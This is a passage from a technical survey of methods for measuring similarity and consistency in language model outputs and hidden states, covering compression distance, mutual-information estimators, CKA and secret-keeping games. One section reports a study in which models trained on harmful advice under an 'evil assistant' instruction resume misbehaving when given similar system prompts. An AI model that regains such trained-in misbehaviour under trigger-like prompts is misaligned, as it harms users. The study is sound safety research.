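File compression offers a way to compare texts without a critic. Compression programs shorten a file by exploiting patterns in it, so two texts with patterns in common take up less space when compressed together than when compressed separately. If C(x) is the compressed length of text x, and xy is the two texts joined, the normalised compression distance is

NCD(x,y) = [C(xy) − min{C(x), C(y)}] / max{C(x), C(y)}

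Suppose two replies compress to 400 and 500 bytes separately and to 700 bytes together. Their distance is (700 − 400)/500 = 0.6. If they had no patterns in common, they would take about 900 bytes together, and the distance would be about 1. The distance between identical texts would be close to 0.

The distance between two responses can be small just because they are similar in length or use the same characters. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, control for this by shuffling the bytes, the units in which a computer stores text. They collected up to 50 responses from each of 38 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts, the same prompts as in *Artificial Hivemind*. They made 20 randomly shuffled copies of every response, which kept its length and bytes, and computed the distances between the shuffled responses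 too. For each prompt, they fitted a line that predicts the original distance between two models' responses from the shuffled distance. Their score is the actual distance minus the predicted distance, averaged over the prompts. A negative score means that two models' responses are more alike in structure than their length and bytes would predict.

The control can separate pairs of models whose original distances are nearly equal. One pair had an original distance of 0.675 and another had 0.678, but their scores were −0.047 and +0.013. In the example from the first pair, the models wrote closely matching one-line titles. In the example from the second, the responses had similar meanings but elaborated on them differently.

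Tieman and Markou tested whether models with similar responses also make the same mistakes. They measured how often each pair of models gave the same wrong answer on ten separate benchmarks, correcting for chance. After they controlled for ability and similarity of meaning, pairs with higher scores shared fewer wrong answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.216. The byte-shuffling control was essential because, when they controlled only for ability, the correlation was −0.148 for their score but +0.101 for the original compression distance, which alone would have suggested the opposite conclusion.

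The result also depended on the compression program. With the common program gzip, the correlation was between −0.07 and +0.07, depending on which embedding model measured similarity of meaning. Three other versions of the score gave negative correlations with every compressor tested. In an experiment with artificial texts, gzip benefited much less than the chosen program, PPMd, when two texts followed the same statistical rules without sharing phrases. The average distance on a subset of the same responses ranged from 0.686 to 0.934 across compressors, so a distance has no fixed meaning unless the compressor is named.

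In an appendix, Tieman and Markou applied the method to repeated responses from a single model, which is closer to measuring self-consistency. For each model and prompt, they split the 50 responses into 25 pairs and averaged the pairs' compression distances. The overall average was 0.614, and model averages ranged from 0.483 to 0.719, so some models repeated themselves considerably more than others. The average cosine distance between embeddings, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity, was 0.197.

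These two measures ranked the models similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.875, but put 115 of the 703 pairs of models in a different order. Some models, including DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, varied more in compression distance than in embeddings, while others, including Mistral-Nemo, varied less. Tieman and Markou say that the appendix doesn't establish whether compression adds anything to embeddings. It seems to add little to a ranking of models by how much they repeat themselves.

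The byte-shuffling control removes the effects of length and character frequency, but not those of topic, vocabulary and standard phrases, so it doesn't replace the shuffled-pair baseline. Someone testing a single model should therefore also measure the distance between its responses to different prompts. The control score is also relative to the other models in the study, so adding or removing models can change it.

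### Trained estimators and three checks

The remaining methods use a neural network to estimate Shannon information directly. One approach trains a network to give a high score f to real pairs and a low score to shuffled pairs, and then calculates

(average of f over real pairs) − ln(average of e^f over shuffled pairs)

With exact averages, this would be a lower bound on the mutual information. The second average is hard to estimate from a sample because a few rare pairs with very high scores can dominate it. McAllester and Stratos consider the best possible result, in which every real pair in the sample scores F and every shuffled pair scores 0. The formula then gives F, however large F is. But if 1 in N of all shuffled pairs also scores F, a sample of N shuffled pairs still has at least a 25 per cent chance of missing them all. A trustworthy bound must allow for such missed pairs, which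 limits it to about ln N, or 4.6 nats for 100 pairs. McAllester and Stratos also found an error in a published proof that MINE, one such method, needs only a moderate number of samples.

They suggest estimating two entropies and subtracting one from the other. For text, the experimenter can use a language model to measure how hard a reply is to predict, first alone and then given the other reply. If the reply's surprisal is 300 nats alone and 260 nats given the other reply, the estimate is 40 nats. This method can give values far above the certification ceiling, but it provides no guarantee. An imperfect model overestimates both entropies, so their difference can be too high or too low.

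In a test of self-consistency, the estimate of shared information will often be too high, because any reply from the same model reveals general habits that a shuffled-pair baseline removes. Suppose that conditioning on another reply to the same prompt reduces a reply's surprisal from 300 to 260 nats, and conditioning on an unrelated reply reduces it from 300 to 280. Then 20 of the 40 nats come from the model's general habits, not from the prompt.

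Newer estimators are designed for long sequences of tokens. *Information Estimation with Discrete Diffusion* (2026) uses diffusion, in which a network learns to restore corrupted data. The paper compares this method with an older one based on distances between neighbouring data points. The older estimator was reasonably accurate when the true shared information was 10, but got worse as the data became longer and more strongly related. It also overestimated a true value of only 0.5 in a test with very long data.

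Nobody knows the true mutual information between two real replies, so the experimenter has to test an estimator on cases where the right behaviour is known. For example, replies to unrelated prompts should be independent, so pairs of them should score close to zero. The plug-in estimator fails this test with ten categories and 100 pairs. A trained estimator can also fail if it has memorised its training pairs, so the test pairs should come from prompts it hasn't seen.

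Another check uses the data-processing inequality. Deleting the second half of each reply, or replacing each reply with its final recommendation, should not increase the estimate. In Robertson and Koyejo's results, TVD-MI failed a check of this kind when changing the case of letters raised the average score by 0.07. Changing case adds no information, so the true value can't have risen, and the change must have affected how the critic judged the texts.

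The third check is additivity. If the experimenter joins two unrelated pairs, so that each side contains replies to two separate prompts, the Shannon information should be the sum of the two original values. The plug-in estimator can fail this test badly. For two sets of 100 pairs of unrelated answers, where each answer falls into one of ten equally common categories, the estimate averages 0.48 nats per set. Joining the sets creates 100 possible combinations on each side and raises the estimate to about 3.5 nats, although the true value is still zero.

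TVD-MI should fail the additivity check because it cannot exceed 1. If two unrelated pairs each have a true TVD-MI of 0.55, joining them should give a value between 0.55 and 1, rather than 1.1. If the critic's score for the joined pairs falls below 0.55, the longer texts have made the comparison harder, and its scores for long replies may understate how much information those replies share.

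## Comparing hidden states between runs

Anyone who has a model's weights can compare its hidden states between runs, even before a run finishes, whereas a critic or a compression program can compare only the text the model has written. The usual score is activation similarity, the mean cosine similarity between hidden states taken at the same point in repeated runs. The score depends heavily on which point the experimenter chooses.

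### Where two runs can first differ

Hidden states at the end of the prompt are the same in every sample, as explained earlier, so comparing them does not measure the model's consistency. A model that always gives the same answer and one that gives 30 different answers would both have an activation similarity of 1 there.

As *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty* (2025) points out, the model computes each new hidden state by a fixed rule, with no randomness. Runs can therefore diverge only after the program has drawn different tokens or, with an agent, a tool has returned different text. An experimenter can save the texts and compute the hidden states later, but these states hold no record of a run beyond its text. They can still indicate which differences in the text affect the model's computation most. For example, changing one digit may change the hidden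 state much more than rewording a sentence.

### Choosing tokens, steps and layers

An experimenter can use the hidden state of a single token, usually the last, or average the states of many tokens (mean pooling). Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026) compared the two in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*. They asked Qwen3-14B to imagine the scenes described in 1,024 image captions, and checked whether captions of similar-looking images produced similar hidden states. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the average over the 128 tokens the model wrote scored 0.410, higher than any single token. The average over the prompt's tokens scored only 0.184. The generated texts differed across five random seeds, but the scores had a standard deviation of about 0.005. The results were therefore stable over the whole set of captions, though individual captions may have varied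 more.

Averaging hidden states across tokens can hide differences between runs. It cancels some of the variation, so mean-pooled states tend to look more alike than single-token states. It can also obscure a difference that appears in only a few tokens, such as the name of the recommended drug. The hidden state at the last token before a decision is a better choice for testing whether runs are about to decide the same thing.

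The choice of which vectors to compare can greatly change the result. *Lost in State Space* (2026) examined Mamba, a type of model that carries a running summary of the text from token to token. For ten sentences on unrelated topics, the final summaries had a mean cosine similarity of 0.9999, while the averages of the model's token outputs had a similarity of 0.453. If two runs' final summaries had a similarity of 0.999, they would therefore be less alike than those of the unrelated sentences were on average.

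An agent's hidden states are compared at the same step in each run, so runs that finish early drop out of later comparisons, and these runs may differ from the rest. In Mehta and Datta's experiment, 99 of the 100 questions had at least two usable hidden states at step 1, 94 had them at step 4, and 65 at step 5. The questions missing at step 4 had short runs of similar length, so the later comparisons left out some of the steadiest cases.

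The choice of layer matters because a model works out its answer over successive layers. In *Isotropy Cliffs*, Coskun, Rottach and colleagues (2026) recorded the hidden states of five open models at the end of multiple-choice questions. In each model, the states abruptly began to group by answer between two neighbouring layers. In Qwen3-8B, this change came between layers 23 and 24. On one set of science questions, answers decoded directly from the states were correct 33 per cent of the time before the change and 96 per cent after it. Comparing earlier layers would therefore reveal little about whether two runs favour the same answer.

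At the same point, the variance of the states became concentrated in fewer directions. That concentration alone can change the typical cosine similarity, so a rise in similarity from one layer to the next doesn't show that the runs have converged.

The output of layer 0, the initial word lookup, depends only on the current token, so two runs that end a step with the same punctuation mark have identical layer-0 states. Mehta and Datta found that higher similarity at this layer went with more variable behaviour in Llama and Qwen, the opposite of the pattern in later layers. They suspected that repeated final tokens were responsible and left the layer out of their interpretation.

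### A few dominant dimensions

Suppose two hidden states are (10, 1) and (10, −1). Their cosine similarity is 99/101, or about 0.98, because the large first number dominates the calculation. If every state the model produces has a first number close to 10, that number carries little information about the run. Centring the states, which means subtracting the average state, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a cosine similarity of −1.

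Real models have such dimensions. In *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, Parupudi (2026) tested 19 models that turn sentences into vectors. In GPT-2, one of the 768 dimensions held 41 per cent of the variance, and two random sentences had an average cosine similarity of 0.996. The newer Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B were also among the nine models whose variance was concentrated in this way. The largest values in the hidden states also differ between models, reaching about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B but only 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B, according to *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025). A cosine similarity of 0.95 can therefore mean different things in different models.

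Parupudi tested two remedies by checking how well each score matched human labels of sentence pairs. The first compared the rank order of the numbers in each vector, so that a huge number counts only as the largest. On the nine affected models, its average correlation with the labels was 0.053 higher than that of cosine similarity. The second removed the ten directions with the most variance, which raised the correlation for cosine similarity from 0.324 to 0.417. Removing ten random directions barely changed the gap between the two scores, so the dominant directions probably caused it. On the other ten models, removing the top directions slightly reduced accuracy because those directions contained useful information. These tests compared different sentences, not repeated runs, so the best remedy for runs may be different.

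Centring has a trap of its own. The average must come from many different prompts, not from the runs being compared. If an experimenter subtracts the average of n runs from each of them, the results must add up to zero. When they have equal lengths, their mean pairwise cosine similarity is then always

−1 / (n − 1)

or −0.11 for ten runs, however consistent the model is. Even with correct centring, a shuffled-pair baseline is still necessary, since states from unrelated prompts may have something in common.

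### Similar states and steady behaviour

Mehta and Datta conducted the most direct study of activation similarity in agents. Their agent used Llama-3.1-70B to answer 100 questions from HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from several documents. It could search, retrieve a document or finish, and had at most 25 steps. The researchers ran each question ten times at a temperature of 0.5 and recorded the hidden state at the last token of each step, in every eighth layer. For each question, step and layer, they averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs of runs, as in the formula for whole texts.

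They compared this with the coefficient of variation of the number of steps, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. If a question's runs take 12 steps on average with a standard deviation of 3, its coefficient is 0.25.

The correlation of −0.35 mentioned earlier comes from step 4 and layer 40, and its 95 per cent interval runs from −0.51 to −0.16. The quarter of questions with the most similar states had about a quarter of the variation of the least similar quarter. There was no such relationship at the first two steps. The pattern recurred in two other models and on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need several steps of reasoning:

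| Model | Questions | Step | Layer | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | HotpotQA | 4 | 40 of 80 | −0.35 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | HotpotQA | 4 | 64 of 80 | −0.65 |
| Phi-3-Medium-14B | HotpotQA | 4 | 16 of 40 | −0.36 |
| Phi-3-Medium-14B | HotpotQA | 5 | 16 of 40 | −0.58 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | StrategyQA | 3 | 72 of 80 | −0.83 |

The direction is consistent, but the strongest step and layer vary from case to case, so anyone applying the method to a new model or task would have to find them again.

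Mehta and Datta also built a monitor that uses the hidden states of unfinished runs to predict whether a question's runs will be steady or variable. Given one steady and one variable question chosen at random, it ranked them correctly 81 per cent of the time with three runs per question and 97 per cent with ten. But this test left out the middle 60 per cent of questions, which are the hardest to classify. When they included every question and split them at the median, the ten-run score fell to 73 per cent, while the best alternative reached 85 per cent.

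Overlap in the text that runs retrieved is still the better predictor of variation, with a correlation of −0.63. The hidden-state correlation was −0.31 after controlling only for which documents the runs retrieved, but controlling for the full text brought it to 0.09, indistinguishable from zero. Text overlap can also be measured a step earlier and without access to the model's weights.

The relationship also depended on how hard the questions were, with a correlation of −0.57 on the easy half of HotpotQA and −0.02 on the hard half. Mehta and Datta could not establish why. This seriously limits the method's usefulness, because an agent's reliability matters most on difficult tasks.

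Similarity didn't predict whether the runs would agree on an answer or whether the agent was right. Average similarity was 0.903 for questions the agent usually answered correctly and 0.932 for questions on which its runs mostly agreed on the same wrong answer, a difference that could be due to chance.

The follow-up experiment kept the context the same up to step 3, then compared three continuations. One had no new instruction, one had neutral filler, and one had an instruction of similar length to commit to a strategy.

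| Added after step 3 | Similarity at step 4 | Variation in run length | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.922 | 0.112 | 92.3% |
| Neutral filler | 0.979 | 0.132 | 90.2% |
| Instruction to commit | 0.995 | 0.095 | 90.8% |

The instruction to commit reduced variation by 28 per cent compared with the filler, but its advantage over adding nothing was not significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. The filler raised activation similarity almost as much as the instruction did, yet the agent's behaviour became, if anything, less consistent between runs. Adding the same text to every run makes the hidden states more alike whether or not it affects what the agent does. A long system prompt or a fixed format for each step could have the same effect.

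### Using similarity to choose an answer

Other researchers use the similarity between samples to pick the best one. Majority voting doesn't work for programs or summaries, because two good ones rarely match exactly. *Agreement in Representation Space for Open-Ended Self-Consistency* (Ontalvilla, Azkune and Ormazabal, 2026) converts each sample to a vector, groups the vectors and chooses the sample closest to the centre of the largest group. This improved accuracy over random choice by up to 17 percentage points in mathematics and 4 in programming. Summaries improved by about 1 point on a measure of shared words.

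The researchers obtained these results with a separate embedding program. When they used the hidden state of each sample's last token instead, results were usually slightly worse, often by no more than one or two points. The model's hidden states therefore contain much of the information the method needs, but there is little reason to prefer them when a good embedding program is available.

*Representation Consistency for Accurate and Coherent LLM Answer Aggregation* (2025) describes a method that groups samples by their final answer, then scores each group by its size and the similarity of its hidden states. The idea is that an answer is less trustworthy if the model reached it in very different ways. *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (2026) describes two related methods. Latent Self-Consistency trains its own representations for finding the majority answer, and ModeX searches for the dominant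 response in a network of similarities. Like majority voting, these methods all fail when the most typical answer is wrong, and hidden states may not reveal such cases. In Mehta and Datta's experiment, hidden states were as similar for confidently wrong answers as for correct ones.

Mean cosine similarity also doesn't show how the samples are arranged. Suppose five of ten hidden states point in one direction and the other five point at right angles to it. The mean pairwise similarity is 20/45, or 0.44. It would also be 0.44 if all ten pointed in different directions, with a similarity of 0.44 between every pair. In the first case the model arrives at one of two states on each run, while in the second it arrives at a different state every time.

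*Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) describes EigenScore, which can distinguish these cases. It takes the middle-layer state of each sample's last token and calculates eigenvalues, which measure how far the samples spread in each independent direction. For vectors of length 1, the two alternatives give two eigenvalues of 5 and eight of 0, while the scattered samples give one of 5 and nine of 0.56. EigenScore adds a small constant to each eigenvalue to avoid taking the logarithm of zero, then averages the logarithms, so the scattered samples score much higher.

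### Predicting when a trained behaviour returns

The end of the prompt is a useful place to compare hidden states when the prompts differ. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues, 2026) makes the comparison there to study a behaviour that training had suppressed but not removed. Training a model on narrowly harmful material, such as bad medical advice, can make it misbehave on unrelated topics. Inoculation prompting is meant to prevent this by adding an instruction such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to every training example. The model then tends to misbehave only when given that instruction or something with the same effect.

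Kwon and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 in this way on five sets of harmful advice. The smaller models misbehaved in 1.2 per cent of replies on average with no system prompt and in 48.1 per cent with the original instruction. Other system prompts gave rates in between. For each system prompt, they measured how similar the hidden state before the reply was to the average hidden state during training. They measured misbehaviour with different questions.

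| Behaviour | Model | Hidden states | Text embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misbehaviour | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Misbehaviour | Qwen2.5-14B | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Writing in capitals | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| Writing in capitals | Qwen2.5-14B | 0.92 | −0.19 |

The figures are rank correlations between similarity and how often the behaviour returned. In the second experiment, the researchers trained the models to write in capitals while instructing them to do so. An instruction not to use capitals closely resembles one to use them, which may explain why text embeddings did so badly in this experiment.

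Hidden states had one advantage in this comparison, because the researchers swept the layers and chose the one with the highest correlation, while the text embeddings came from one fixed program. However, the sweep used held-out prompts, and the gap for capitals is probably too large for this advantage to explain. The results don't show that similar hidden states cause the behaviour to return, but they could help a developer decide which prompts to test.

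### Comparing different models

All runs of one model share the same coordinates, so the first number in one hidden state corresponds to the first number in another. This isn't true of separately trained models. Suppose two models are identical except that two numbers in their hidden states are swapped, so (1, 2) in one is (2, 1) in the other. The cosine similarity of these two states is 0.8, and for (2, −1) and (−1, 2) it is −0.8, even though both models represent everything in the same way. Many models also have hidden states with different numbers of entries, so their cosine similarity can't be computed. Further training can shift the coordinates too, so two checkpoints (saved versions) of one model may have to be compared as if they were separate models.

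The solution is to compare how each model arranges a whole set of prompts. Let X be a table with one row for each of n prompts, containing the first model's hidden states, and Y the same for the second model, both after centring. Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) is

CKA(X,Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where Xᵀ is X with its rows and columns exchanged, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1.

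Suppose four prompts ask about chess or football, in English or French. One model's hidden states, X, are (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), so they separate the prompts equally by topic and language. Another model's states, Y, are 1, 1, −1 and −1, so they separate the prompts only by topic. This gives ‖XᵀY‖² = 16, ‖XᵀX‖ = 5.66 and ‖YᵀY‖ = 4, so the CKA is 16 / (5.66 × 4) = 0.71.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) first measures how dissimilar every pair of prompts is within each model. It then calculates the rank correlation between the two lists. Orthogonal Procrustes distance instead looks for the rotation or reflection Q that brings one set of states as close as possible to the other:

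d(X,Y) = min ‖X − YQ‖

A simpler alternative, mutual nearest neighbours, finds the k prompts closest to each prompt in both models and reports the average share that they have in common. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, set out what each measure treats as equivalent:

| Measure | Two models count as the same if |
|---|---|
| Linear CKA | one set of states is a rotated, reflected or uniformly rescaled copy of the other |
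| RSA | both rank the pairs of prompts in the same order of dissimilarity |
| Procrustes distance | one set is a rotated or reflected copy of the other, at the same scale |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | every prompt has the same neighbours in both |

These scores describe a whole set of prompts and don't show which prompts the models treat alike. Saha, He and Khosla (2026), in *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations*, solve this by rotating the states of all the models into one shared space. They start from the average of all the models' states, rotate each model to fit that average, recalculate the average and repeat. They can then score each new input j by the mean cosine similarity between every pair of the N models:

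S_j = (1 / (N(N − 1))) Σ cos(y_pj, y_qj), over all models p ≠ q

This is the average that Mehta and Datta used, with models in place of runs, so it could provide the comparison with other models that activation similarity otherwise lacks.

A rotation in thousands of dimensions can fit chance patterns, so Saha and colleagues tested theirs on inputs they had not used to fit it. They used 12 language models and 300 new inputs, and checked whether an input's state in one model was closest to the same input's state in another. It was for 55 to 97 per cent of inputs, depending on the model, compared with 0.3 per cent expected by chance. In a similar experiment with image models, agreement was higher for typical images than for cluttered or ambiguous ones, and higher where more models gave the same label, whether or not that label was correct.

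### High scores from unrelated states

CKA can be close to 1 for models that have nothing in common. If the hidden states have d dimensions, and the variance is spread evenly, the expected score for unrelated states is about

d / (n + d)

With 8,192 dimensions, as in Llama-3.1-70B, and 100 prompts, the similarity score for unrelated hidden states is 0.99. With 1,024 prompts, it is still 0.89. The inflation is usually smaller for real hidden states because their variance is concentrated in fewer directions, but it grows with the width of the model. Gröger and colleagues prove that scores are also inflated for models that do share something. In their example, the true score is below 1, but the measured score approaches 1 as the number of dimensions grows while the number of prompts stays fixed.

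*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) recommends a debiased version of CKA, which runs from −1 to 1 and should be close to 0 for unrelated states. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) shows that a common corrected version of CKA can be far too low when researchers record only some of the neurons. This is a serious problem for brain recordings, but experimenters working with a language model can avoid it by saving every dimension.

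Gröger and colleagues offer a more general correction, which works for any similarity score with a known maximum. As in any permutation test, they shuffle the prompts in one table and recompute the score, perhaps 200 times. They then find the threshold τ that only 5 per cent of the scores exceed, counting the original score among them. If the original score is s and the maximum is 1, the calibrated score is

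max( (s − τ) / (1 − τ), 0 )

With a threshold of 0.90, a CKA of 0.95 becomes 0.5 and a CKA of 0.89 becomes 0. This is a stricter version of the shuffled-pair baseline because the amount subtracted is a high value among the shuffled scores instead of their average.

Searching through layers creates a second kind of inflation. Two models with 80 layers each have 6,400 pairs of layers, and the highest of 6,400 scores will be high even if the models are unrelated. To correct for this, the experimenter has to shuffle the prompts in the same way for all layers, record the maximum score, repeat this many times, and set the threshold from those maximums. Calibrating each pair separately and then taking the maximum doesn't correct for the search.

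A well-known earlier result suggested that as language models improve, their hidden states become more like those of image models. Gröger and colleagues repeated the analysis with 204 pairs of models and 1,024 captioned images. The correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA with image models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after calibration, while the correlation for mutual nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. More capable language models do seem to match image models more closely in which items are close to each other, but there is little evidence that the overall arrangements converge.

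Scanning can produce false positives within a single model too. Mehta and Datta found their main result by checking 55 combinations of step and layer. If the 55 tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5 per cent level would be 94 per cent. Neighbouring layers give similar results, so the real chance is lower, but one of their results at step 1 had a p-value of 0.048 and pointed in the opposite direction. The main result is more secure because its p-value of 0.0003 is below the corrected limit of 0.05/55, or 0.0009, and the researchers fixed the expected direction before they ran the replications. The sizes in the table of replications are probably somewhat too high where they come from the best of several layers.

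Shuffle tests of self-consistency have two limits. Rewordings of the same question aren't independent, so if the prompts include them, the experimenter should shuffle whole questions and keep each question's rewordings together. The test is also very easy to pass. Each hidden state depends on the question, so two runs of one model on the same 100 questions will almost always have more similar states when the questions are matched than when they are shuffled. Passing shows only that the model responds to its input, so the size of the similarity score matters more than its p-value.

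*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a brain-scanning study that found apparent activity in a dead fish because it didn't correct for making thousands of comparisons. The paper recommends repeating an analysis on versions of the model with randomised weights to compare the results. For activation similarity, this would mean running the saved texts through an untrained network of the same design. That network will also produce similar states for similar texts, so only the similarity beyond that level can come from what the model learned in training.

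## Testing whether a hidden choice persists within a conversation

A chatbot asked to think of a number and keep it secret will usually reply that it has thought of one. Activation similarity can't show whether it has, because that score compares separate runs. Latent state persistence is the ability to keep something fixed within a single conversation without stating it in the text. Most tests of this ability are guessing games in which the model answers questions about its secret.

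### Where a choice could be stored

In *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It*, Kocakir and Ugurdag (2026) rule out the model's weights and the service's cache of hidden states as places to store a secret number. As with the private coin flip, two conversations with the same text cannot have different secret numbers.

A model could make the same hidden choice in every sample. For example, it might compute "seven" from the prompt, keep it in its hidden states and use it to answer every later question.

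*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) proves that a model that sees only the transcript cannot keep a secret word if the same transcript could go with more than one secret. Suppose the pattern so far is "_ a _ e", which fits both "cake" and "game", and the player guesses K. The right reply is yes for "cake" and no for "game", but the model has one set of probabilities for its reply, so it cannot be right for both words. The proof does not rule out a model that always picks "cake" after that transcript.

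Reasoning models can also write the number in reasoning that the user doesn't see. If the service deletes this reasoning after each turn, the number is lost too. Kocakir and Ugurdag report that OpenAI now lets developers keep the reasoning and that newer Claude models keep it by default. If a model succeeds by reading the number there, its success isn't evidence of latent state persistence. The same applies to the game of Twenty Questions in *Lying to Win* (2026), where the model has to write its selected object in a separate field on every turn.

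### Probabilities that should sum to one

Huang and colleagues derived a test that needs no access to hidden states. Suppose a model picks a number x from 1 to n, and the experimenter asks whether it is i. If the model reports its choice honestly, it says yes only when x = i. If the choice also doesn't depend on the question, the chance of a yes is the chance that the model picked i. The model always picks exactly one number, so

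Σ P(yes | asked about i) = Σ P(x = i) = 1

For example, if a model picks seven in 60 per cent of conversations and three in the rest, it should say yes 60 per cent of the time when asked whether its number is seven, 40 per cent of the time when asked about three, and never when asked about any other number.

The study tested 17 models, most released in 2024 or early 2025. Each trial contained an instruction to think of a number from 1 to 10, a scripted reply claiming to have done so, and one question. There were 200 trials for each number.

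| Model | Sum of yes rates |
|---|---|
| 11 of the 17 models | below 0.05 |
| o3-Mini | 0.205 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.465 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.640 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.980 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 1.085 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 1.195 |

One of the eleven low values is −0.005, presumably a misprint, since a sum of rates cannot be negative. When models did say yes, they most often said it to seven. The May and November 2024 versions of GPT-4o both scored 0, so the August version's score near 1 did not hold across the model family.

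### What the sum cannot detect

A sum far from 1 shows that at least one assumption is false, but not which one. Let a be the chance that a model says yes when asked about its stored number, and b the chance that it says yes to any other number. The sum is then

a + (n − 1)b

A model with no stored number can have the same chance of saying yes to every number, so that a = b.

| What the model does | a | b | Sum for n = 10 |
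|---|---|---|---|
| Stores a number and reports it honestly | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Stores nothing and says yes one time in ten | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Stores a number but always says no | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A model that answers at random can pass this test, while a model that stores a number can fail it by habitually saying no. Such a habit is plausible because a guess among ten numbers is usually wrong, and Huang and colleagues themselves suggest it as an explanation for the low sums. One control is to write the number into the conversation and then ask about it. If the model still says no, its sum of zero is not evidence about its memory.

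Changing the range is another check, since a model with a stored number should score 1 at every range. Huang and colleagues tried this with the August version of GPT-4o:

| Highest number | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0 | 2.18 | 1.60 | 0.92 | 2.03 | 1.09 | 0.08 | 0 |

With three numbers to choose from, the model said yes to each about 73 per cent of the time on average, which gives a score of about 2.2. Its score near 1 for ten numbers was therefore a coincidence. Varying the range would not catch a model that says yes one time in n, where n is the number of options, because that model scores 1 at every range.

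The scripted reply also allows a stricter test. The text before the question was identical in every trial, so any stored number had to be the same too. If GPT-4o had stored a number and reported it accurately, its answer would have been yes every time for that number and never for any other. Instead, its answer was yes in 60.5 per cent of trials for seven, 20 per cent for six and 12.5 per cent for eight. These rates rule that out, even though they sum to roughly 1.

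### Asking copies of the same conversation

Follow-up questions can reveal a model that answers at random. If the experimenter asks about all ten numbers in one conversation, a model with a stored number should answer yes exactly once. A model that answers yes at random, with a probability of one in ten for each question, will give exactly one yes in only 39 per cent of conversations. It will give none in 35 per cent and more than one in 26 per cent.

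But once a model has answered yes for four, it can use that answer to answer no for every other number without having stored anything. Experimenters can again avoid this by copying the conversation before the first question and asking each copy about a different number. If GPT-4o answered ten copies at the rates above, the chance of getting exactly one yes would be about 49 per cent.

Baldelli and colleagues used this design with Hangman and with a medical exercise in which the model plays a patient with a secret diagnosis. After four turns, they asked one copy to reveal the secret. They asked other copies about five candidates that fitted the conversation so far, including the revealed secret. A model passed if it confirmed the revealed secret and rejected the other four candidates. Each figure below comes from 50 games.

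| Model | Hangman, reasoning deleted | Hangman, reasoning kept | Diagnosis, reasoning deleted | Diagnosis, reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2% | 94% | 2% | 66% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 12% | 82% | 26% | 54% |
| Qwen3 32B | 4% | 94% | 12% | 16% |
| Qwen3 235B | 12% | 98% | 14% | 82% |

A model that said yes to each candidate independently one time in five would pass about 8 per cent of the time (0.2 × 0.8⁴), so the Hangman scores without reasoning are close to what chance could produce. GPT-OSS 120B scored higher on diagnosis, at 26 per cent, perhaps because the symptoms already mentioned made one illness stand out. Separate copies could then name the same illness without having stored it.

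Copies also help distinguish a habit of saying no from other failures. The smaller GPT-OSS model typically rejected every candidate, including the one it had revealed. The larger one often confirmed several words in Hangman. In the sum-to-one test, these failures would move the score in opposite directions, so a mixture of them could look like success.

A model that always names the same secret would pass this test too, so the experimenter also needs to report how often each secret occurs across conversations. Mutual information was needed for the same reason, to distinguish keeping the result of a coin flip from a habit of saying heads.

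### Playing until the model contradicts itself

Longer games test whether all of a model's answers fit at least one possible secret. In Huang and colleagues' yes-no game, the model is asked to think of an object and then answer questions comparing its volume, length, weight, density or hardness with that of other objects, such as whether it is heavier than an elephant. A game ends at the first contradiction or after 250 questions. GPT-4o-Mini lasted 41 questions on average and never reached 250 without a contradiction in 200 games. GPT-4o lasted about 75 questions on average and reached 250 without a contradiction in 13.5 per cent of its games.

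They then gave GPT-4o extra help. In one version, the system prompt listed the correct order of the objects on every scale. In another, the experimenter named the secret object at every step, so the model had nothing to remember.

| Help given to GPT-4o | Average questions before a contradiction | Games finished |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.6 | 13.5% |
| Correct order of objects | 55.3 | 3.0% |
| Secret object named at every step | 68.3 | 21.0% |
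| Both | 87.8 | 27.5% |

Huang and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that the main obstacle is keeping the object in mind. Naming the object at every step raised the share of games GPT-4o finished only from 13.5 to 21 per cent, barely more than chance would explain. Even with both kinds of help, it finished only 27.5 per cent. Much of the failure must come from mistakes in the comparisons themselves. Over 250 questions, about one such mistake in every 160 answers is enough to reduce the share of finished games to 21 per cent.

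In November 2026, Kocakir and Ugurdag ran a similar test by playing five games of Bulls and Cows with ChatGPT Voice. The host picks a five-digit number with no repeated digits and, after each guess, reports how many digits are in the right place and how many belong elsewhere in the number. There are only 27,216 possible numbers, so a program can check after every reply which ones remain.

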